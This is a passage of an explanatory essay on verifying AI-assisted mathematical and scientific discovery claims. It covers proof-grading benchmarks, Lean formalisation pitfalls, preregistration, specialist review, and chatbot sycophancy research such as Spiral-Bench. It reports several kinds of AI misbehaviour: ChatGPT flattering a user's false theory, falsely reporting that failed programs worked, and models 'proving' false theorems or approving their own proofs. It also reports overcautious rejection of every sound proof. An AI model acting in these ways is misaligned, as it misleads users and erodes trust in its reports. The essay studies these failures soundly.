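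Mathematical proofs give a clearer measure, because experts can say which ones are wrong. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems, and seven models then graded the same proofs. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 87.7% of the good proofs and 39.6% of the bad ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. That would raise a one-in-1,000 chance that a proof is correct to about one in 450.

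Models can also be far too strict. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs written in a lightly formal style. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs, and a related model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, accepted 28 of the 53 flawed ones. An error rate measured on one kind of proof is evidently a poor guide to the error rate on another.

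Both errors turned up in research-level mathematics too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary model checkers missed the flaws in ten invalid proofs and also flagged valid ones, often over standard conventions the proofs left unstated. A system that checked the proofs step by step caught all ten flaws and passed eight of 11 valid proofs. One of the other three valid proofs divided by quantities that could be zero under the stated conditions, although experts take for granted that they aren't. Catching all ten flaws is encouraging, but a checker that misses a quarter of all flaws would still do so about 6% of the time.

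Human graders don't agree perfectly either. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts, marking out of seven, gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

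Since 2025, the strongest models have become much more honest about what they can't prove. *BrokenMath* (2025) found that models would "prove" false theorems, especially when the problem was hard, and that no remedy fully stopped this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) runs a harder version of the test, using claims that recent papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said in the other 91 that it couldn't find a proof.

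Some current models are less reliable. A model that always declines to answer would score 66.7%, and none of the models with downloadable weights beat that. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, scored 39.8% in October. The test uses precise statements and a single request, so it doesn't measure what GPT-6 Astra would do after three weeks of conversation with someone who badly wants it to agree.

A person with a precise conjecture can use this honesty by giving a strong model the bare statement, without the old chatbot's argument, and asking one new chat to prove it and another to refute it. This is cheap. When Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave OpenAI models up to three attempts at each of 200 conjectures from recent preprints, the median cost per attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71.

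Checking a result in a new chat with the same model removes the influence of the old conversation, but the model still tends to miss the same kinds of errors. In Jenne and colleagues' study, models proposed 125 proofs and counterexamples, and a new instance of the same model checked each one. The new instances approved 84% of them, and GPT-6 Astra Pro approved all 17 of its own. No experts checked the results, so nobody knows how many of those approvals were correct. A model from another company is a better choice, though it may miss some of the same errors.

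A fresh model is most useful when it finds a specific error that the user can confirm, such as a formula that gives the wrong answer for a simple case. A confirmed error is good evidence against the claim, no matter how often the model is wrong about other things.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) it relies on. This check is independent of the chatbot that helped make the claim, even if the chatbot wrote the formal proof. The check is no longer independent if the chatbot also wrote the formal statement and nobody else has read that statement.

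A formal statement can look right and be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that uses "natural numbers" instead of positive whole numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

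Anyone who tried to prove the statement would immediately discover that mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. For example, in the project to verify the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, a bound in the argument contained a constant that could be different for each packing. The intended statement needed one constant for all packings. The difference is like that between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother".

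People can also cheat, or let a chatbot cheat for them, by adding the hard part of the theorem as an axiom. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, told other Lean users that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". He noted that cranks' proofs often didn't compile. He also recalled two complete outsiders who had proved theorems close to his field. Their proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians refereed them anyway.

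Software can now catch most such tricks. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses a checker called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator rejects a submission that changes the statement, redefines a term in it or adds an axiom beyond Lean's standard three, and it rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Someone still has to write the trusted copy. In the discussion under Rute's post, Timothy Chow pointed out that this is much easier for a famous conjecture than for an obscure lemma in someone's preprint. Amateurs working on Erdős problems have an advantage because volunteers have already translated many of the problem statements into Lean.

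Formal proof has become much easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) links to instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. An amateur can buy the same subscription but may not be able to tell whether the Lean statement matches their claim.

Some correct proofs still cannot be checked in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues gave models 53 recent theorems with short formal statements, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of them. A true claim can fail because it relies on standard results missing from Lean's library, Mathlib. If about half of true claims and all false ones fail, a failure only halves the odds that a claim is true. Very long proofs are also hard to run. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician it asked to look at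 the proof had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores because his own ran out of memory.

### More checked proofs than readers

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, around 38 of the Lean files don't state the main theorem of their paper, and OpenAI never said that they did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could wrongly assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

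Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement means what the author says it means, and whether the result matters. Lean checks only the first. They measured the files that OpenAI released with ten earlier results in August 2026 and found the proofs were 379 times as long as the statements.

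Readers can leave the proofs to Lean, but they still need to check the statements. These relied on 218 definitions written specially for the release, instead of Mathlib's, which many people have checked. One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns algebraic objects called von Neumann algebras. Its formal statement was only 223 lines long, but judging it took someone who knew both the subject and Lean. A critic soon objected, in what appeared to be machine-written text, that the construction lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the objection. According to Kallel and El Louadi, no qualified specialist had publicly settled the matter four weeks after the release.

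Suppose, with invented figures, that the specialists in a field can spare a total of 200 hours a month and that judging one formal statement takes 20 hours, so they can judge ten a month. If 50 machine-checked results arrive each month, the backlog grows by 40 a month, however little effort the proofs take.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine could do this job, even in principle. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, one would first need a formal version of the question, and that version would need checking too. The argument shows that Lean can't certify the match. But a human reader doesn't certify it either, and only gives an informed judgement. The argument doesn't rule out a language model that gives equally good judgements. Jiang and colleagues describe software that scores how well a formal statement matches its source, and say that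 it may reduce the effort of human review without replacing it.

A working proof can also be indirect evidence that its statement is right. The start-up Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of algebraic objects. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that apparently no person has carefully checked. The best evidence that they are correct is that the proof works, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false. This reasoning is much weaker for a statement that could have become trivial by accident.

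In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. An amateur with one result would be much safer using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist and asking someone who knows the subject to read the statement.

### Prediction and experiment

Lean can't test a claim about the physical world. For such claims, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* recommends stating a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designing an experiment that could refute it, preregistering the prediction and then running the experiment. Preregistering means publicly recording the prediction and the planned analysis before collecting data, which anyone can do for free on the Open Science Framework website. If the experiment would be too expensive, the post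 suggests shrinking the hypothesis until it is simple enough to test.

Preregistration prevents people from choosing the analysis after they have seen the results. Suppose a theory is false, and each way of analysing the data has a 5% chance of seeming to support it. If someone tries 20 unrelated analyses, the chance that at least one seems to support it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A chatbot can suggest and run 20 analyses in an afternoon, which makes this problem worse.

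The prediction also has to be one that rival theories don't make. If a new theory of gravity predicts that dropped objects fall, it will pass its test, but the likelihood ratio is 1 because the existing theory predicts the same thing.

One commenter objected that this isn't what makes something science. Scientists also do observational studies, fit formulas to data and build instruments. They may propose a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one, or work out a prediction and leave the experiment to others. The commenter worried that people who claim a breakthrough would see the steps as a standard invented to exclude them, and suggested asking instead whether they know the current state of the field and have worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists.

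The post's author agreed with most of this, but worried that saying so would give readers who have been fooled "a way-too-tempting escape hatch", because they would assume that their own ideas don't need a testable hypothesis either.

The commenter is right that a discovery can start without a hypothesis. Hanny van Arkel had none when she asked about the blue smudge. But the advice is for people whose confidence may rest on a chatbot's agreement, and they need something that could contradict the chatbot, whether an observation or an experiment. A theory that nobody could check in any way would be a poor candidate for an exception to this advice.

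As a cheaper first step, the commenter also suggests comparing the theory's numerical predictions with existing data. A new theory of gravity has to give the right orbit for Mercury before anyone has a reason to pay for an experiment. Someone other than the chatbot should do the calculation or at least read the code, since ChatGPT reported success when Brooks's programs made no progress.

### Searching for earlier work

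A literature search can show that a result is already known, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the result is new. Suppose that three in ten apparently new results are already known, as the record for AI solutions to Erdős problems suggests, and that a search finds 80% of known results. If the search finds nothing, there is still about an 8% chance that the result is already known. A search can miss a paper that uses different terms or treats the result as a special case of something more general.

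Chatbots are useful here because they can search for the same idea under several names. A commenter on the LessWrong post found related work to be one of the most productive things to ask a language model about, partly because the answers also show whom to contact. But people need to open the papers themselves, because a model's account of what a paper contains can be wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues planted false descriptions of cited work in their astrophysics papers. A system designed to download and read the cited papers found 46.7% of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%.

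Even a complete search may not settle whether an idea is original. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that a small change to a known method may solve a famously difficult problem, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

### Reading by a specialist

Review by a specialist is the only check that covers whether an argument is right, whether it proves what the author thinks it does, whether it is new and whether it matters. It also takes the most effort, and AI has made the reading harder. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the first round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. The models overstated the published results they cited and made crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where they were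 hard to find. Google's system produced six proofs that seemed correct, but experts disagreed about one of them.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the organisers recruited 30 referees for the second round, three for each of ten problems, and brought them together at Harvard for two days in June. The referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which AI system had written them. If all 30 worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of specialist time.

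The referees' verdicts show how much careful reading can find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one system's solutions because they contained so many errors, then kept only the remaining solutions on which the referees clearly agreed. Of the 16 left, the referees had judged three essentially flawless and 13 in need of major revision.

Specialists can miss errors, as the referees of Hsu's physics paper apparently did, and they can reject sound work, as they did with Heegner's proof. Their time is also scarce, so it makes sense to try the easier checks first. The LessWrong post recommends sending specialists the shortest and simplest version of the claim, with links to the fresh model's evaluation, the preregistration and the raw data, and one sentence on why the result matters. One commenter thought people could write to specialists sooner, as long as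 they show one or two brief results and ask what to do next.

### How fields differ

How far these checks can go depends on the kind of claim. The times below are rough.

| Claim | First check | Time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | Calculate | Minutes to hours | Whether it refutes what the conjecture's author meant |
| A faster program | Run it on new test cases | Hours | Whether it is faster on other cases |
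| A proof of a precise statement | Lean or a specialist | Hours to years | Novelty, and for Lean, what the statement means |
| A new physical theory | Compare it with existing measurements | Days to months | Whether its new predictions are right, which may take years to test |
| A theory of consciousness | None that all sides accept | Unknown | Nearly everything |

Counterexamples are the easiest to check, though a correct one can still be worthless. Some of those that Jenne and colleagues collected relied on an exception that the conjecture's author had probably forgotten to exclude. One was a graph (a network of points and lines) with a single point and no lines. Some of the models' responses included a note that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, and those responses often also listed changes that would rule it out.

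Most open problems in mathematics require a general proof, not an object that a computer can test. So Lean is more important for these problems, and an amateur without a formal proof may wait a long time for someone to read their work.

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether the world behaves as a theory predicts, which is the question that matters most. A theory can be mathematically correct and still be false. Existing measurements quickly eliminate many new theories, but testing the ones that survive may require an instrument nobody has built. Good evidence for Croll's idea about ice ages came from the ocean floor more than a century after he proposed it.

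There may be no known way to test a theory of consciousness as a whole. Researchers can ask people what they experience and compare the answers with brain activity, but they disagree about which theory the results support, and the method is hard to apply to animals or machines. A chatbot's statement that it is conscious can't serve as a test, because the chatbot learned from text by people who describe their own experience. Someone with such a theory can still look for a part of it that makes a testable claim, such as which images people will notice when they see them for a twentieth of a second. If the prediction fails, that part is probably wrong, but a successful prediction may not support the rest of the theory, because other theories may well predict the same thing.

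## What a chatbot should say to a user who believes in a discovery

Brooks told ChatGPT about his theory before he told any mathematician, and its early replies shaped what he did for the next three weeks. A chatbot in that position can agree with the claim, dismiss it, treat the belief as a symptom of illness, or try to assess whether the claim is true.

### Four ways to reply

The best reason for a chatbot to agree with a user is that new ideas need some patience. Someone who has just noticed a pattern in the prime numbers may give up mathematics if the first response is a list of objections. Agreement is also correct when the user is right, and it does little harm when nothing depends on the idea. It is the wrong response when the user is going to act on a false claim, as Brooks did when he warned the police. A chatbot can usually encourage the user without agreeing, by saying that the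 question is worth exploring.

A chatbot that tells everyone with a new theory of physics that they are almost certainly wrong will almost always be right, and the message is hard to misread. Gemini's estimate of "approaching 0%" helped to end Brooks's belief. Brooks had asked how likely such a framework was to be wrong, which a base rate answers well, but a base rate is a poor answer to someone who asks whether a particular proof works. A chatbot that says no to every proof would have rejected Price's correct one, and its no has a likelihood ratio of 1, just like ChatGPT's yes to Brooks. It also gives the user no reason they could check, and the user can easily find another chatbot that says yes.

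Treating the belief as a symptom makes sense because some of these users are ill. The man with mania in Østergaard's report needed treatment much more than a critique of his method for predicting the stock market. A long technical discussion late at night could have made him worse by keeping him awake. But a chatbot can't diagnose anyone, and a strange theory is weak evidence of illness. Illness also doesn't show that a claim is false, since someone in a manic episode can have a correct proof.

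A chatbot should assess the claim by default. This is the only response that depends on what the claim is, so it can be right about both Brooks and Price. But assessment can go badly wrong. Models sometimes approve wrong proofs, and a mistaken assessment full of calculations is probably more convincing than a compliment. ChatGPT appeared to be assessing Brooks's claims when it ran programs and reported that they had worked. Assessment also fails when the claim has no definite meaning, and it can be the wrong priority when the person is in trouble.

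### Distress and lack of sleep

A chatbot should look for signs of illness other than the theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 users with grand theories are in a psychiatric episode. Judging by the theory alone, a chatbot might flag 40 of the 50 and 190 of the other 950, so only about one in six of the people it flagged would be ill. If it waited for separate signs, such as two nights without sleep, it might flag 30 of the 50 and 19 of the others, so about three in five would be ill. Waiting would mean missing 20 ill people instead of ten, which is a serious harm, but the chatbot would tell 171 fewer healthy people to see a doctor.

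OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the document describing how it wants its models to behave. In one example, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no distress. In the approved reply, the chatbot asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention something the user was thinking. In another, the belief has begun to cause stress, and the user wants help listing reasons the newscasters might be targeting them. The chatbot declines to supply reasons, mentions that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.

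A third user says they feel incredible after two nights without sleep, feel close to universal truths, and want the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply recommends rest and talking to a professional or a loved one, and doesn't list any flights.

The question about the newscasters is good because it asks for evidence against the belief. The same reply starts less well, because the chatbot tells the user that they really seem to have noticed a strong link, and someone looking for confirmation could stop reading there.

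These examples suggest how to handle a discovery claim from someone who is unwell. Suppose a user writes that they haven't slept since Tuesday and have just settled P versus NP. The chatbot should first say that the lack of sleep is concerning, and suggest rest and a person to call. It should not help with steps that are hard to undo, such as resigning from a job or sending the kind of warnings that ChatGPT drafted for Brooks. If the user asks about the proof, the chatbot should answer briefly and honestly, because refusing to discuss it could look like suppression. A detailed review can wait, and the chatbot can explain that a correct proof will still be correct after a week of sleep. This gives the user a reason to stop for the night without first having to admit that they are wrong.

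### A formula for prime numbers

Suppose a user has worked out *n*² + *n* + 41 for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. The values begin 41, 43, 47, 53 and end with 1,601, and all 40 are prime. The user believes that the formula always gives a prime and asks whether this is a discovery. Nothing in the message suggests distress. A good reply might be:

> You're right that the formula gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39. It fails at *n* = 40, where 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41. You can check that on a calculator. Leonhard Euler wrote about this pattern in 1772, so it isn't new, but it's a good one to have noticed. If you'd like to go further, you could try replacing 41 with other numbers. With 7 the formula fails at *n* = 1, but 11 and 17 both give long runs of primes. Can you find any others that do?

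The reply credits the user with what they got right. Forty primes in a row are not a coincidence, and the user's only mistake was to assume that a pattern that held in 40 cases would hold in all of them. The user can confirm the mistake without trusting the chatbot by checking on a calculator that 41 × 41 is 1681.

A user might answer that 40 is the only exception. The chatbot could then explain why the formula fails there: 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, and adding one more 41 makes 41 × 41. At *n* = 41 every term is a multiple of 41, and the value is 41 × 43. Every term is again a multiple of 41 at 82, 123 and every later multiple of 41, so the formula fails infinitely often. It still produces unusually many primes, including 86 of its first 100 values.

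The suggested next question leads to some deep mathematics. If *q* replaces 41, the formula gives primes for every *n* from 0 to *q* − 2 only when *q* is 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 or 41. The list stops at 41 because of Heegner's 1952 theorem about unique factorisation.

If the chatbot had agreed, the user might have announced a formula that fails at the next number. If it had dismissed the claim on the grounds that amateurs don't find formulas for primes, it would have been right to reject the formula, but the user would have had no way to see why.

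### A claim with no clear meaning

Now suppose the user writes that 41 is the number at which time resonates, and that this is why the formula produces primes. The chatbot can no longer point to a failure at *n* = 40, because no calculation bears on whether time resonates. It can still deal with the part about primes, and then ask what the rest means:

> Mathematicians can explain the run of primes without mentioning time. I can't tell you whether time resonates at 41, because I don't know what that would mean. Do you mean it as a metaphor, or do you expect some measurement to come out differently? If it's a measurement, which one, and how different would it be?

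A chatbot shouldn't call this claim false, since nobody has yet said what would make it true, but calling it profound would be worse. The user has to explain what the claim means, and may realize while trying that they had no clear meaning in mind.

The main danger here is that the chatbot supplies the missing meaning itself. It could define "resonates" as a vibration at 41 hertz, write an equation for it and run a simulation. The user would then have something that looked like physics, and might not realise that the chatbot had made up the physical content. This happened to Brooks, whose theory even got its name from ChatGPT. If the user asks the chatbot to choose a meaning, it can offer one as an example, while making clear that testing the example would not test the user's idea.

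The reply should also be short, because several pages of respectful analysis would suggest that the theory has enough substance to analyse. If the user answers with three more undefined terms, the chatbot should ask what one of them means and not discuss the theory until the user answers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's pre-launch tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have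 confirmed this, and it went with the users' ratings. It has since promised to block a launch over such behaviour, even when the ratings are good.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and the restored version more balanced. Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI restored that version, so the early praise for chronoarithmics apparently came from a model that OpenAI considered acceptable.

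OpenAI's Model Spec would support the reply about primes. The facts in an answer should be the same however the user phrases the question. When users want a critique of their ideas, the model should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The approved reply includes praise for the poem's detail and a note that it doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a reply that contains only the praise.

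OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't favour scepticism, so if ChatGPT had confidently told Price that his correct proof was nonsense, that answer would have ranked last, along with its assurances to Brooks. A separate rule on fairness gives the example of two students who submit the same proof under different names and should receive the same mark. By that standard, an amateur's proof should get the same mark as if a professor had submitted it.

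However, the rule against sycophancy is only a default. OpenAI gives it the same level of authority as its rule against lying, and a user's explicit instructions can override rules at that level. A user who asks only for encouragement may therefore get it.

OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Users often present a discovery as a premise instead of asking whether it is real. For example, a user might say they have broken modern encryption and ask which agency to warn. A chatbot that simply names an agency has accepted the claim.

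Anthropic addresses theories more directly in its system prompts, the instructions that it places before each conversation in its apps. *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) tells Claude to evaluate theories critically and to point out errors, missing evidence and unclear statements. Claude must never begin by calling an idea good, fascinating or profound. This rule may affect more than the opening, because a reply that starts with praise is likely to continue with it. If Claude can't tell whether an idea is meant literally or as a metaphor, it can assess the idea both ways, which would suit the claim about time.

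In this prompt, Anthropic wants Claude to present its criticisms as its own opinion. That is polite and suits disagreements about interpretation, but it seems unwise for matters of fact, such as 1681 being equal to 41². A user who badly wants the formula to work could treat that wording as permission to ignore the calculation.

A more recent prompt, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), covers users who may be losing touch with reality. Claude can validate their emotions without validating false beliefs, and it should share its concerns openly. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality, which gives some protection to a user who is stubborn but right.

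In these situations, Claude is also supposed to avoid revisiting the conversation or its own earlier behaviour. This may spare a fragile person an argument about who said what. But someone whose confidence rests on a chatbot's praise needs to know that the praise was worthless as evidence. Brooks needed Gemini's help to get ChatGPT to take its praise back. Even a very gentle reply would have room for one sentence retracting the praise.

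Anthropic also trains Claude with a much longer document, which it calls a constitution. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the company released it in January 2026 and that it runs to more than 35,000 tokens, or word fragments, over ten times the length of the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the constitution, seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts and engaging critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation. A model that did both could reject chronoarithmics and accept Price's proof.

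All of these documents describe what the companies are aiming for. They are not evidence of how the models behave.

### Why long conversations are harder to correct

Once a chatbot has called an idea revolutionary, it tends to keep praising it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a stress test based on this tendency. The company takes part of a real conversation in which an older Claude model was sycophantic, gives it to a new model as if the new model had written the replies, and grades what the new model writes next. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 had trained on similar scenarios, but so much else had changed between the two models that the researchers can't tell how much this training helped.

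Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said in the New York Times article about Brooks (summarised by Longreads) that a chatbot in a long conversation can have difficulty recognising that it has wandered into absurd territory. One reason is that every step can look reasonable. Suppose a theory develops over 30 steps, and each has a 95% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A chatbot that judges only the latest message could approve every step without considering whether the whole theory was likely to be true.

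In a long conversation, the instructions at the start can also lose influence, so Anthropic sometimes adds a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following them.

The user may argue with a correction. Anthropic used an automated grader to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Sycophancy was most common, at 38%, in conversations about spirituality, probably the closest of the nine topics to a grand theory of reality. These figures don't prove that pushback causes sycophancy, since people may argue more about questions that are already hard to answer frankly. But someone who has spent three weeks on a theory will almost certainly push back, so the chatbot has to maintain its correction through several rounds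 of objections.

A correction is hard to accept when the same chatbot has endorsed the theory in dozens of earlier messages and the user has made plans, and perhaps told friends, because of them. The chatbot could make it easier by summarising the whole theory in a few plain sentences, as a stranger might present it, and then assessing the summary. If the summary sounds absurd, the user can see that for themselves.

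### How models behave in tests

In *Spiral-Bench*, the AI researcher Sam Paech tests how models treat a user who is easy to convince. A language model called Kimi K2 plays the user, the model under test replies, and another model judges the conversation. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the judge looks for risky behaviour, such as excessive flattery, support for delusions and dangerous advice. It rates the intensity of each instance from 1 to 3, and a weighted average gives a safety score from 0 to 100.

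In August 2025 results based on 30 simulated conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Paech called the DeepSeek model "the lunatic". One of its replies told the user to prick a finger and smear a drop of blood on a tuning fork. OpenAI has since removed GPT-5 and o3 from ChatGPT, so these scores are a poor guide to what people use now, but they show that models released within months of each other can differ greatly.

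*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) relied on people for much of its grading. The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and the API, the connection software developers use. Each conversation began with one of 14 prepared messages, most of them about conspiracies or showing signs of mania or psychosis, and Kimi K2 then played the user for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every turn of the 56 conversations.

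In the chat interface, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. Only GPT-5 suggested outside help more often as the conversations went on.

GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat interface, and GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed completely between two tests two months apart. Automated tests normally use the API, so their scores may not reflect what ordinary ChatGPT users see. The study provides less evidence about discoveries, because only one of its 14 opening messages, used in four of the 56 conversations, involved a user developing a theory.

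OpenAI also reports that it has trained its models to respond better to signs of psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* includes isolated delusions among the less severe signs the company tries to detect. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses to sensitive conversations, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. This is useful evidence about how the models respond to people in distress, but it probably has little bearing on how they respond to a calm person with a wrong proof.

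A chatbot can correct a claim and still flatter the person who made it. For example, it could explain that the prime formula fails at 40 and then add that only a rare mind would have seen the pattern. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's self-image and tests 11 models for it. In an example from Anthropic's work on personal guidance, a user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer, while Claude Mythos Preview declined, saying it had too little information to judge.

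### Models that reject sound ideas

Models score well on tests like Spiral-Bench by resisting a user who is easily led astray. A model that dismissed every idea could do well on them, even if it would have told Price that his proof was wrong. Paech nicknamed another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, "the cold shower". Its bluntness may be what a user in a spiral needs, but the test can't show whether it would also be blunt with someone who was right.

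Models can also be too negative. In one test of AI reviewers, DeepSeek-V3 rejected every sound proof. Efforts to reduce sycophancy could make this worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters often preferred agreeable answers most strongly when the user was right, so a developer who simply penalised agreement would penalise many correct answers.

Expert consensus is a good reason to doubt a claim that the chatbot can't check. Attacks on relativity have failed for a century, so a chatbot that can't test a new one should say that it is probably wrong. But a chatbot shouldn't reject a claim because of consensus when it could check the claim in a minute, as it could with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

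Researchers seem to have studied excessive agreement much more than excessive rejection. *SycoBench-600* (2026) measures both, using 600 multiple-choice questions. It puts pressure on a model by expressing doubt, appealing to authority or suggesting a wrong answer, and also tests whether the model accepts a correct suggestion while resisting an incorrect one. Among seven widely used assistants, willingness to change an answer did not by itself mean a model was good at telling which suggestions to accept, so a model that seems open-minded or firm may still have poor judgement.

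### Testing with matched claims

A fair test of how chatbots handle discoveries would need true claims as well as false ones, and each true claim should resemble a false one as closely as possible. The prime formula provides such a pair:

- *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime.
- *n*² + *n* + 41 is never divisible by a prime smaller than 41.

An amateur could arrive at either claim from the same 40 values. The claim that the formula always gives a prime is false, as *n* = 40 shows. The claim that no prime smaller than 41 divides any value of the formula is true. Suppose such a prime *p* divides the value at some *n*. Then *p* also divides the value at *r*, the remainder when *n* is divided by *p*. Since *r* is less than 40, the value at *r* is one of the 40 primes the user has already found. Those are all at least 41, so *p* can't divide it. A chatbot that always agrees would accept both claims,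 and one trained to be skeptical of amateurs' ideas about primes would reject both, so a chatbot has to work through the mathematics to judge both correctly.

The claims also need to arrive in the same manner. If all the true ones came in calm, well-organised messages and all the false ones in capital letters, a model could get a perfect score by looking at the style. Researchers could avoid this by writing a calm version and an excited version of every claim. A model's results might then look like this (the figures are invented):

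| | Calm message | Excited message |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 85% | 55% |
| False claims accepted | 25% | 5% |

The full table shows that this model rejects 95% of false claims from excited users, but also 45% of true ones, compared with 15% of the same true claims from calm users. A test that used only false claims from excited users would miss this and make the model look very safe. Its rejections are weaker evidence that a claim is false when the user is excited. A rejection multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.2 (0.15/0.75) for a calm user and by 0.47 (0.45/0.95) for an excited one.

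No published test appears to have all of these features. *SycoBench-600* includes both correct and incorrect suggestions, but they are answers to multiple-choice questions rather than theories a user has spent weeks on. *Syco-bench*, a separate test with a similar name, holds an idea constant and measures whether a model favours it more when the user claims it as their own. Spiral-Bench and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* use long conversations with an excitable user, but neither pairs that user's false claims with true ones.

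Finding suitable true claims is the hardest part of building such a test, because any famous result may already be in the model's training text. Researchers could take theorems from preprints newer than that text and make a false version of each by changing one condition. A simulated amateur could then present either version over 50 or 100 messages, sometimes calmly and sometimes with growing excitement, before asking the chatbot whether the discovery is real.

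## What AI companies, archives and forums can do

Even a good chatbot will sometimes be wrong, and some users will act on its mistakes. The company that runs it can look for problems across weeks of conversation and millions of users. Archives, forums and specialists see only the claims that result from those conversations, and have to decide how to screen them.

### Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcript

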